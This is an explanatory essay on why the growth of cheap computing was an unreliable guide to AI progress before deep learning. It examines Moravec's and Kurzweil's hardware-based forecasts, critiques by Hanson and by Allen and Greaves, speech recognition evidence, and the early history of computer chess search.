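# Why hardware doubling was a poor proxy for AI capability before deep learning

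## The hardware curve and the argument built on it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a computer chip doubles about every two years. From the 1980s until about 2012, several forecasters used it, or a looser idea of steadily cheaper computing, to predict the progress of artificial intelligence. The best known are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The forecasters estimated how much computing a human ability takes, found the year in which an affordable machine would supply that much, and expected the ability at around that date. These abilities included speech recognition, translation and question answering. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

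Computing power serves here as a proxy for machine intelligence, which has no agreed unit of measurement. Records of computer speeds and prices, by contrast, go back many decades. But people used the name "Moore's law" for several quantities that grew at different rates.

### Transistors, speed and price

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through only five data points and extended it to 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's online account, *1965*. The points were the number of components on the most economical chip between 1959 and 1964, and the line gave a doubling every twelve months. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* credits the popular figure of 18 months to David House, an Intel executive, and adds that Moore never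 formally agreed to it.

The growth described so far is in the number of transistors on a chip, which rose faster than processor speed. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008) compares an Intel processor from 1974 with one from 2006. The transistor count had grown about 64,000-fold and the clock speed, the number of basic steps per second, about 1,500-fold. Processors also came to do more work in each step, but that gain was only 14-fold over nearly 20 years.

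The hardware curve, the growth over time in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, matters most for the forecasts. The economist William Nordhaus measured it directly in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) by comparing the cost of running standard bundles of calculations on 253 devices. He found that the cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 per cent a year after that, which means it halved about every 22 months in the earlier period and about every 13 months in the later one. Between 1982 and 2001, performance grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law implies. So when Moravec and Kurzweil were making their forecasts, the hardware curve was, if anything, steeper than the law they relied on, and slow hardware growth probably doesn't explain whatever went wrong.

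### When single processors stopped speeding up

For about thirty years, anyone with a slow program could wait for a faster machine. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains why. When engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and each switch takes about 1/2.7 of the energy. The product of these three numbers is about 1, so the new, faster chip gives off about as much heat as the old one.

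In the early 2000s, the speed of a single processor stopped rising by 40 to 50 per cent a year. Designers found it hard to keep lowering the voltage, they had been raising clock speeds faster than the shrinking of transistors justified, and chips were approaching 130 watts, the most that air cooling can carry away. Transistor counts kept doubling, so Moore's law in the strict sense still held, but from 2004 manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors ("cores") on one chip.

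A program written as one sequence of instructions runs barely any faster on two cores than on one. Speech recognition researchers quickly ran into this problem. In *Using parallel architectures in speech recognition*, Cardinal, Dumouchel and Boulianne (2009) spread their recogniser over several cores, and it ran only 1.3 times faster. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Parallelizing Speech Recognition*, Chong, Friedland and colleagues redesigned theirs for a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, and it ran about 11 times faster overall. The heavy arithmetic sped up 17.7 times, but the search through thousands of candidate sentences sped up only 4.4 times because its parallel parts must keep exchanging results.

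A dollar still bought more computing power each year. The research group Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. But from the mid-2000s, how much a program gained from this depended on whether someone had rewritten it to use the new hardware.

### The compute a program uses

The hardware curve tracks how much computing power a dollar buys. From here on, compute means the number of operations a system actually uses, which can grow much faster or slower than the curve because budgets change too. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol about twenty years later. Processor chips had become about 100 times better in between,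 and a larger budget let AlphaGo use about 75 times as many, giving it roughly 7,500 times the computing power.

Something similar holds now. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, which compounds to only 2.2-fold in two years. Most of the remaining growth must have come from increased spending.

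The purpose of the operations also matters. Developers use training compute once, to fit a system to its data. Compute in use is what the finished system needs each time it transcribes a sentence or chooses a move. Researchers use experimental compute for trial runs to find out which ideas work, and most of those runs produce nothing that is released. Nearly all of Deep Blue's compute was compute in use, while a speech recogniser also needs plenty for training.

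Experimental compute is the easiest kind to overlook, and it may be where cheaper hardware helped most before deep learning. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009) looked back over three decades of their field and credited cheaper computing with letting researchers run ever more complex algorithms in a reasonable time, which they defined as less than a day for a meaningful experiment. A faster machine can help a laboratory in this way even if the recogniser it builds is no bigger than before. At present-day companies, experiments and other work outside final training runs take a large share of research and development spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent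 of OpenAI's spending of this kind in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent.

### How much rests on the doubling time

If computing power doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Small differences in *d* become very large differences in growth. Take the 21 years from 1988 to 2009, for which speech recognition has a good run of test results:

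| Assumed doubling time | Who used it | Growth, 1988 to 2009 | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Moore in 1975, for transistors | about 1,450 times | 20 |
| 18 months | House, at Intel | about 16,000 times | 15 |
| 12 months | Baker and colleagues, as the fast end of their range | about 2.1 million times | 10 |

Baker and colleagues defined Moore's law as a doubling of computation for a given cost every 12 to 18 months, so even within speech research the phrase could mean anything from 16,000-fold to 2 million-fold growth over 21 years. Nordhaus's measured rates for the decades after 1985 compound to roughly 150,000-fold growth between 1988 and 2006, whereas doubling every two years gives 512-fold. Any comparison of progress in speech recognition with a thousandfold growth in computing therefore needs to specify how computing was measured.

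The same formula can be rearranged to forecast a date. If a task needs *R* times more computing than people can afford today, the wait is *d* × log₂(*R*) years. Because of the logarithm, errors in *R* change the wait fairly little. A forecaster who underestimates the requirement by a factor of ten is out by 3.3 doublings, which is under seven years even at the slow rate. Errors in *d* matter much more, since halving the doubling time halves the wait. Understandably, forecasts of this type seemed sturdy, because Moravec could be wrong by a factor of ten about the brain's computing power and still come within a decade of the right date. But this holds only if machines gain the ability as soon as enough computing is available.

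### The three steps

The inference from cheap chips to a machine that can take dictation has three steps in it, and each can fail separately:

1. Cheaper computing reaches AI programs.
2. The programs do better because of it.
3. Better scores mean the ability that was forecast.

Moravec himself described a long period in which falling hardware prices did not give AI programs more computing power, because laboratories were also spending less on their machines. In the mid-1960s AI researchers had access to machines costing $10 million, by the early 1980s they were using $100,000 minicomputers, and by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. The typical AI program therefore ran at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990.

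*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, close to Moore's law. This finding and the stall Moravec described could both be right, because MIPS measures speed, while training compute also depends on how long the machine runs. The trend also rests on only 19 systems, chosen because they were notable. Moravec's stall ended around 1990, and by his account personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997. The years after 1990 are therefore the fair test of his argument, since faster hardware was finally reaching AI researchers.

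The best evidence on whether programs improve because of extra computing comes from running one program on one set of test data with different amounts of compute, to see whether its score keeps climbing or levels off. Computing power and scores rising together over twenty years is much weaker evidence, because training data and methods also improved during that time. Baker and colleagues thought that the simplest and best way to improve a recogniser was to give it more relevant training data. Cheaper computing surely made it easier to process that data, but people still had to collect and transcribe it.

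The claim does well in some fields. Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance. These figures come from correlations, so other things that improved at the same time may account for part of them. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought a roughly fixed gain, such as a third of a degree of accuracy in three-day weather forecasts or 6.7 points on a 100-point scale for predicted protein structures. Exponential growth in hardware therefore gave linear progress. However, none of the five is a language task, and a weather model or a game-playing program can use extra operations for a finer grid or a deeper search, while a translation program may have no such obvious use for them.

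Forecasters said least about the remaining step, from scores to the ability itself. Someone who predicts that computers will understand speech means speech in kitchens and cars, from people with colds. A good score shows that ability only if the system also works outside the test conditions. Baker and colleagues reported that the accuracy of 2009 systems dropped significantly when the audio differed from their training data, in many cases even when the difference was slight.

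### Necessary is not the same as predictive

Arguments about hardware often conflate the claim that progress needed faster computers with the claim that the growth of computing power can be used to predict when a task will be solved. Hardly anyone who worked on speech recognition would deny the first claim, and Baker and colleagues called the growth in computing instrumental to their field's progress. But the need for a certain amount of computing power gives only the earliest date a task could be solved. Forecasting the actual date from hardware requires assuming that everything else the task needs, above all the right method and enough data, will be ready by then.

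Even in chess, where hardware mattered a great deal, computing power could be a poor guide to capability. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more computing power. The 1994 hardware was sufficient, but nobody yet had the program. The amount of computing a task needs therefore depends on the method, and it falls as methods improve.

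Defenders of the forecasts can reasonably reply that cheap computing lets researchers try more ideas, so the missing method should turn up soon after the hardware does. That may well be true, and it is the best reason to take the hardware curve seriously. The dispute is then about how long the delay lasts. The curve is a decent forecasting tool if the method reliably follows within three or four years, but it is little help in predicting dates if the delay can be anything from two years to twenty-five.

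Speech recognition, translation and question answering are good places to measure that delay. The forecasters named them before the results were known, and each had public evaluations that scored competing systems on the same test data. The usual score for speech was the word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. For translation it was BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The evaluations ran for years, often under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so their results can be compared with the price of computing in the same years.

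## Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Moravec made the hardware argument most explicitly in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He estimated how much computing a human brain does and predicted that a $1,000 machine would do as much in the 2020s.

### From the retina to the brain

He began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina handles roughly ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

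100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all nerve tissue does the same amount of computing per unit of volume, the whole brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. He separately estimated its memory at 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between nerve cells).

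The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the multiplication by 100,000 to scale from the retina to the whole brain. He described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the volume ratio anything from 30,000 upwards, so 100,000 is at best a rough figure. Nobody knew, either, whether tissue that detects edges is representative of tissue that handles language or planning. As a cross-check, Moravec noted that the chess machine Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of his estimate of the brain's computing power when it beat Kasparov. This supports the estimate only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec simply called plausible.

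Moravec put the speed of AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS, and getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. He thought the doubling time had shrunk from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would reach 100 million MIPS in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. He forecast that home computers would get there before 2030, which was fairly cautious given how fast he thought computers were improving.

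Moravec expected supercomputers to match the human brain's power much sooner, within a decade, as the largest in 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS. But he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and he saw no point in spending that to imitate one person. His forecast therefore assumes that budgets for AI stay small.

Moravec's evidence that abilities follow from computing power came mostly from computer vision, his own field. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS it could follow a complicated grey patch, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. For 10,000 MIPS he relied on programs that found objects in a cluttered bin. They took about an hour on a 10 MIPS machine, so a machine a thousand times as fast would need under four seconds. The hardware argument is most convincing here because the programs already gave the right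 answer, only too slowly. It doesn't extend to tasks that no program can do at any speed.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By Moravec's own figures, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI did not improve to match. He argued that the computing power available to AI programs had long stayed at about 1 MIPS, mainly because many more groups had to share tight funding.

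Beliefs about hardware also played a part. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. After 1990 the power available to individual programs grew slightly faster than a doubling every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same period, robots that had struggled to cross a room began to drive across the country.

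The economist Robin Hanson doubted that 1 MIPS had been the ceiling. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that AI researchers seemed to have used Connection Machines, supercomputers built from thousands of small processors, before 1990. Moravec spent part of a 1992 sabbatical fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it because the processors spent too long exchanging data. That was only twice the speed of his desktop workstation. According to Moravec, other users had the same experience, and the Connection Machines in AI laboratories mostly went unused.

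Historical estimates of training compute fit the freeze at 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 less well. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21 months, which compounds to about 145,000-fold growth over those thirty years, close to Moravec's figure for computers in general. If AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS throughout, all of that growth must have come from longer runs. A one-minute training run in 1960 would correspond to a run of about 100 days in 1990. Runs on that scale were plausible, since Moravec told Hanson that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen machines at a time, for weeks, over holidays. After 1990 the mismatch reverses, with the training trend giving only 24-fold growth by 1998 against Moravec's 500-fold.

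The 1 MIPS figure is probably right for what an ordinary researcher could normally use, and for a robot that has to react in real time. It looks doubtful for learning systems, which could train for weeks on borrowed machines, though the 19 systems behind the training trend can't settle the question. If learning programs did receive roughly 100,000 times more compute between 1960 and 1990, those decades are evidence that more compute brings little without better methods, and Moravec can't dismiss them.

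Moravec's example from speech recognition was Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS from special signal-processing circuits, and it could transcribe any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. He saw the same pattern as in programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS, engineers had to design the letter detectors by hand, while above 100 MIPS the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

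Sphinx II fits the pattern, but it is weak evidence that hardware was the cause. The system learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers, so the training data had grown along with computing power. One system also isn't enough to tell how a slower computer would have done with the same recordings. Sphinx II used 115 MIPS in 1992, well above the 30 MIPS that Moravec gave for AI programs two years later, so speech recognition was ahead of his curve.

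### Limited by speed or by knowledge

Hanson's main objection concerned the fields Moravec took his evidence from. Moravec had seen progress follow hardware in chess, image analysis, handwriting recognition and speech recognition. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had long avoided exactly these fields because they thought processing speed limited progress there. They had instead chosen fields where they thought the limit was knowledge, and they blamed slow progress on the enormous amount of knowledge that had to be encoded. If they were right, Moravec had taken his evidence from the part of AI where his theory was bound to look good, and there was no particular reason to expect the rest to keep pace with hardware.

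Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reach intelligence through only the conscious surface of thought. Most human intuition, he argued, is unconscious and requires trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also speed up as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast machines, and he expected large AI systems to need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet done. But he still thought that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998.

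Hanson also asked what the theory implied about funding. If progress depends on the speed of each researcher's computer, a government could make faster progress by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a 100 MIPS workstation with support, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year.

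| Researchers kept | Computing each receives | Year in which the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation's worth | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | about 100 times as much | 14 |

Every row depends on the remaining researchers making all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec didn't believe that ten people could, because discoveries come from trial and error and partly from luck, and luck depends on having enough people trying. Hanson replied that the model therefore needed a rule for how quickly successful trials arrive, given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Without one, he noted, the best plan might be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

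Moravec's model has two inputs, hardware and discoveries, but he based his forecast only on hardware. That is reasonable if discoveries come easily once machines are fast enough. Moravec thought they would, because evolution had found human intelligence through a limited number of survival experiments (no more than 10^18, by his estimate) and engineers had already repeated much of that work. This is a reason to expect the search to succeed eventually, but it gives little basis for predicting the decade.

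Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, offered a counterexample in the same commentary. The Fifth Generation project, a large Japanese effort of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but achieved little. Duch thought intelligence required both speed and the right structure. Moravec replied that a mouse can't reach human intelligence with a brain only about a thousand times smaller than ours, and the computers in AI laboratories had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. On that view, early failures showed almost nothing about whether the methods were sound.

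Hanson's two kinds of field can be told apart by giving an existing program much more time than it would normally have. If its answers keep improving, speed was the limit, as with the bin-picking programs. If they stop improving, something else was missing. Moravec placed speech recognition among the fields limited by speed. Translation and question answering look more like Hanson's knowledge-limited fields, since a translator needs to know a lot about both languages and the subject of the text. Moravec nevertheless counted translation among the abilities emerging in the 1990s.

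### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and people still disagree about what the best-known one said. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that, if hardware kept improving at its past rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, criticising a later forecast based on compute, took this to mean that Moravec expected human-level AI in about 2010.

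Moravec's defenders answer that the 2010 date was for a supercomputer, which he never expected AI researchers to have. One passage in the book puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028, and another describes robots working alongside people in half a century. Readers who have gone back to the text also disagree about whether "human equivalence" meant a machine as intelligent as a person or only one with enough processing power. The defenders seem to have the stronger case on the date, and Moravec later recalled predicting that a $10,000 computer would have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030.

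On either reading, the hardware part of the forecast came true early. By the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million in total. Nobody had built a humanlike machine by 2010, or seriously tried to build one on such a computer. So the episode can't refute Moravec, but it shows that a hardware forecast commits the forecaster to little about what machines will be able to do.

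Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose over time. In 1974 he put it at 1 trillion operations a second, based on a count of switching events. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion. His forecast date stayed at roughly 2030 because computer prices had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had assumed, which offset the higher estimate.

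Other methods gave estimates much further apart. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, calculated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS. He got 10 billion MIPS from the connections between columns of cells in the cortex. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000, which amounts to about twenty years at a doubling time of 18 months. A tenfold error in the requirement would change a forecast date only a little, but the real uncertainty was much larger.

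### Kurzweil's dictation software

Kurzweil came to the subject as a businessman who sold speech recognisers. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he explained that he had begun collecting data on technology about thirty years earlier to time his own products, since most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. He came to believe that the price and capacity of any information technology follow a smooth exponential path, which he named the law of accelerating returns. In his account, Moore's law covers only the fifth in a series of technologies that have sustained the growth of computing since the 1890 US census, and as each technology nears its limits, engineers are under pressure to find the next.

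This is a broader claim than Moravec's, because Kurzweil expected software to improve exponentially as well. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, used dictation software as his example:

| | 1985 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | no | yes |
| Training on the user's voice | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Accuracy | relatively poor | dramatically improved |

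Other records from the time broadly support the trend. Time's *Can we talk?* (1986) described a 1,000-word machine that took two and a half minutes to print a single word, several hundred times slower than a person speaks. Garfinkel's *Enter the Dragon* (1998) reported that shops were selling Dragon's continuous dictation program for $99.95 and that it ran on a new PC costing less than $2,000. Three years earlier, pundits had said such a product was unlikely before 2000 and might take much longer.

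The hundredfold fall in the price of dictation systems over fifteen years came partly from cheaper computing and partly from competition and a larger market. According to Speech Technology's *Speech's Price War*, systems of the early 1990s needed a special processor card, which the spread of Pentium computers made unnecessary. The article also reports that when IBM brought out a PC system for about $1,000 in 1992, Dragon and Kurzweil's own company cut their prices to match.

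The bigger problem is that Kurzweil's comparison gives numbers for price and vocabulary but only adjectives for accuracy, which decides whether anyone can use the product. Extra memory improves vocabulary most directly, since a program with more memory can hold a longer word list. A recogniser with 100,000 words may still get many of them wrong. Word error rates on a fixed set of recordings would have tested Kurzweil's claim properly, and such results existed by 2005.

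### Scoring the predictions for 2009

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would create most of their text by speaking to a computer that recognised continuous speech. He also predicted that they would commonly use translating telephones, which turn one speaker's words into the other's language as they talk.

After 2009, Kurzweil graded the book himself. He counted 147 predictions for that year and called 115 of them entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a year or two. Together, these made up 86 per cent of the total. He judged 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

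Outside critics came to very different totals. Kurzweil complained that one had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out the rest. That gives a score of 38 per cent, less than half his own figure, and both numbers depend heavily on which predictions were counted. Kurzweil gave every prediction the same weight, so a forecast of thinner laptops counted as much as one about machines that understand speech. Someone who knew nothing about AI could score very well on that list by extrapolating the size and price of components.

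Kurzweil also graded his predictions generously. He marked as correct the prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, because they carried iPods and phones in their pockets, and he cited as evidence a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also missed on hardware, which his law is supposed to predict best. He had forecast that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009, but IBM was then building such a machine for 2012, and it would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest in existence.

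Kurzweil's forecast of a translating telephone was right to within months about the product's existence but wrong about its everyday use. He conceded that nobody could buy one as of June 2009. By December, several phone applications offered spoken translation between a few pairs of languages, and one, Jibbigo, became the best-selling iPhone application in Japan days after its launch there. Kurzweil argued that he had predicted common use, not ubiquity. But launch-week sales show only that people wanted a translating telephone, not how many kept using one or how well it translated.

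Kurzweil defended his speech recognition forecast in the same way. He wrote that in November 2009 some observers thought large-vocabulary dictation on a mobile phone was still far off, and that a month later Dragon Dictation was the most popular free iPhone application. This is a fair point against those observers, but it doesn't support his claim about how people would write, because in 2009 people still typed the great majority of their text.

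Kurzweil's broader defence was that small errors in timing don't matter, since his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. The argument has some force against people who believe machines will never do these things. It is less useful for choosing a date from the hardware curve, which Kurzweil said was his reason for starting to collect the data.

### Allen and Greaves on software

The most prominent objection to the whole approach came in October 2011, in a *Technology Review* article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. By then the complaint that software lags behind hardware was at least a decade old. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had written that Moore's law "seduces researchers into complacency", and that the problems processors have to solve grow just as impressively as the processors do.

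Allen and Greaves argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would outrun human understanding. They wrote that past rates of progress are not physical laws and will hold "until they don't". They argued that running present software faster would not be enough, because someone would have to write much smarter software, which would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly and irregularly, and described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding the brain reveals more complexity. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) includes long extracts from both sides.

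AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lays out the argument step by step in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. The software could come from understanding the brain in detail, from copying brains without fully understanding them, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each route was unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts commented that they had given only qualitative reasons. Saying that progress is slow and the goal is distant doesn't show that it will take more than 34 years.

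In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". According to the book, better algorithms for one standard type of equation in physics cut the number of operations by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985, or 38 per cent a year, before any gain from hardware. In 1965 a new method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies and forms the first stage of most speech recognisers, cut the work for a typical case about 200-fold, and a later version increased the reduction to 800-fold.

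These impressive numbers support the view that progress in algorithms can rival progress in chips, which the hardware forecasts had neglected. But each concerns a problem whose right answer mathematicians could already define, and the new method reaches the same answer in fewer steps. A recogniser with a faster Fourier transform gets the same frequencies and makes the same mistakes, unless its designers find a good use for the time saved. Allen and Greaves were asking about tasks for which nobody knew what the program should compute.

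Kurzweil also gave figures that help his opponents. He estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Over fifteen years, productivity would grow less than sixfold and price-performance about 33,000-fold. He also accepted that improvements in algorithms are much harder to predict than improvements in hardware, because a single discovery can be worth years of faster chips. He argued that his forecast didn't rely on algorithmic advances, since hardware would keep improving anyway, but Allen and Greaves considered this reasoning a mistake.

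The 2011 reply offered two further arguments, one of which was an analogy with gases. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. Likewise, it argued, individual projects are unpredictable but the overall trend is predictable. The analogy suits the price of computing, which thousands of engineers in competing firms push down in small steps. It suits the discovery of a method for understanding speech much less well, because only a few dozen laboratories were looking for one and breakthroughs were too rare to average into a smooth trend.

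Kurzweil's other argument was that the brain's design must be simpler than its 100 trillion connections suggest, because the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information after compression. Most of the detail, he reasoned, must come from repetition and learning. This puts a useful limit on how complicated the design could be, but is no guide to how long people would take to find it.

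### The long-range dates in 2026

Moravec's hardware date has held up fairly well for processing speed, but not for memory. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 at $999, performs about 56 trillion arithmetic operations a second, a little over half of his 100 trillion. Cheap machines may well pass his figure before 2030. But the card has 16 gigabytes of memory, about 6,000 times less than the 100 million megabytes he thought the brain needed.

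Kurzweil's hardware date has done worse. He told Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that $1,000 would buy enough computing to emulate a human brain by 2020, and that the software would follow around 2030. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he estimated that emulation would require between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations a second and adopted the higher figure to be safe. The 2025 graphics card falls short of that figure by a factor of almost 200.

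The software date seemed the more speculative of the two, but it has turned out better. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under elaborate rules. By late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and programs that hold long, fluent conversations are in everyday use. The prediction now looks far more reasonable than Allen and Greaves would have allowed. Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 remains an open question.

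However, developers achieved these abilities in a way that neither side had favoured. Kurzweil expected engineers to work out the brain's methods from increasingly detailed scans and run them on faster machines. Allen and Greaves thought that software of this quality would first need a science of human cognition. Developers built the systems of the 2020s without either, by training large neural networks on enormous quantities of text. This is closest to building something from scratch, which Allen and Greaves had thought in 2011 was unlikely to progress quickly.

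Moravec was also wrong about how much companies would spend on AI. When a commentator asked in 1998 why nobody should spend $20 million on a humanlike machine, Moravec replied that it would really cost hundreds of millions and that too few people thought the investment would pay off. He preferred to wait for cheap computers, because computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to spending. The most capable systems now run in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and they reached their abilities through spending that grew much faster than hardware improved. A forecaster who tracked only the computing power of a $1,000 computer could have been nearly right about the date of human-level conversation but wrong about its cause.

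## Computer chess and the speed of search

Chess fits the hardware argument better than any other task in AI. For four decades chess programs grew stronger as their machines grew faster, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Extra speed helped reliably because of how these programs choose a move.

### Searching a tree of moves

A chess program lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each of those, and so on for a certain number of half-moves (one turn by one player). This produces a tree whose branches are moves and whose branching points are positions. The program scores each final position, mostly by counting the pieces and judging how freely they can move. It then works backwards, assuming the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best outcome.

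The search tree grows very quickly with depth. With 10 possible moves at each turn, searching four half-moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and searching six ahead takes a million. Real positions usually offer 30 to 40 moves, but the program can skip many of them, because one reply that refutes a move is enough to reject it. If the program examines the best moves first, each extra half-move multiplies the work by only about the square root of the number of moves, or roughly six. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a similar 1991 estimate by David Levy and Monroe Newborn that a machine must be six times as fast to search one half-move deeper.

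Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), counting a draw as half a win. The expected score is 64 per cent with a 100-point lead and 76 per cent with a 200-point lead. Beginners rate around 800 and world champions around 2,800.

Suppose that a chess program, at any search depth, scores 76 per cent against a copy of itself that searches one half-move less deeply. Each extra half-move then adds 200 rating points and takes six times as much computing, so exponential growth in speed produces a steady rise in rating. But the 76 per cent may not hold at greater depths, because an extra half-move should decide fewer games once both copies search deeply enough to find nearly every trap.

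### From Turing's program to Deep Blue

Alan Turing had written a chess program by 1951, but he had to carry out its instructions by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes a move. In 1957 Alex Bernstein, at IBM, wrote the first program to play a full game on a computer. According to Moravec, it "played atrociously". Ten years later MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

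Some programmers tried to make their programs recognise patterns and plan as people do, while others relied on searching as many positions as possible. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories greatly advanced the second approach in 1977, when they built a special chess computer called Belle. By 1980 its circuits could generate and evaluate 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Students at Carnegie Mellon University put a similar design on single chips for Deep Thought, which IBM scaled up into Deep Blue.

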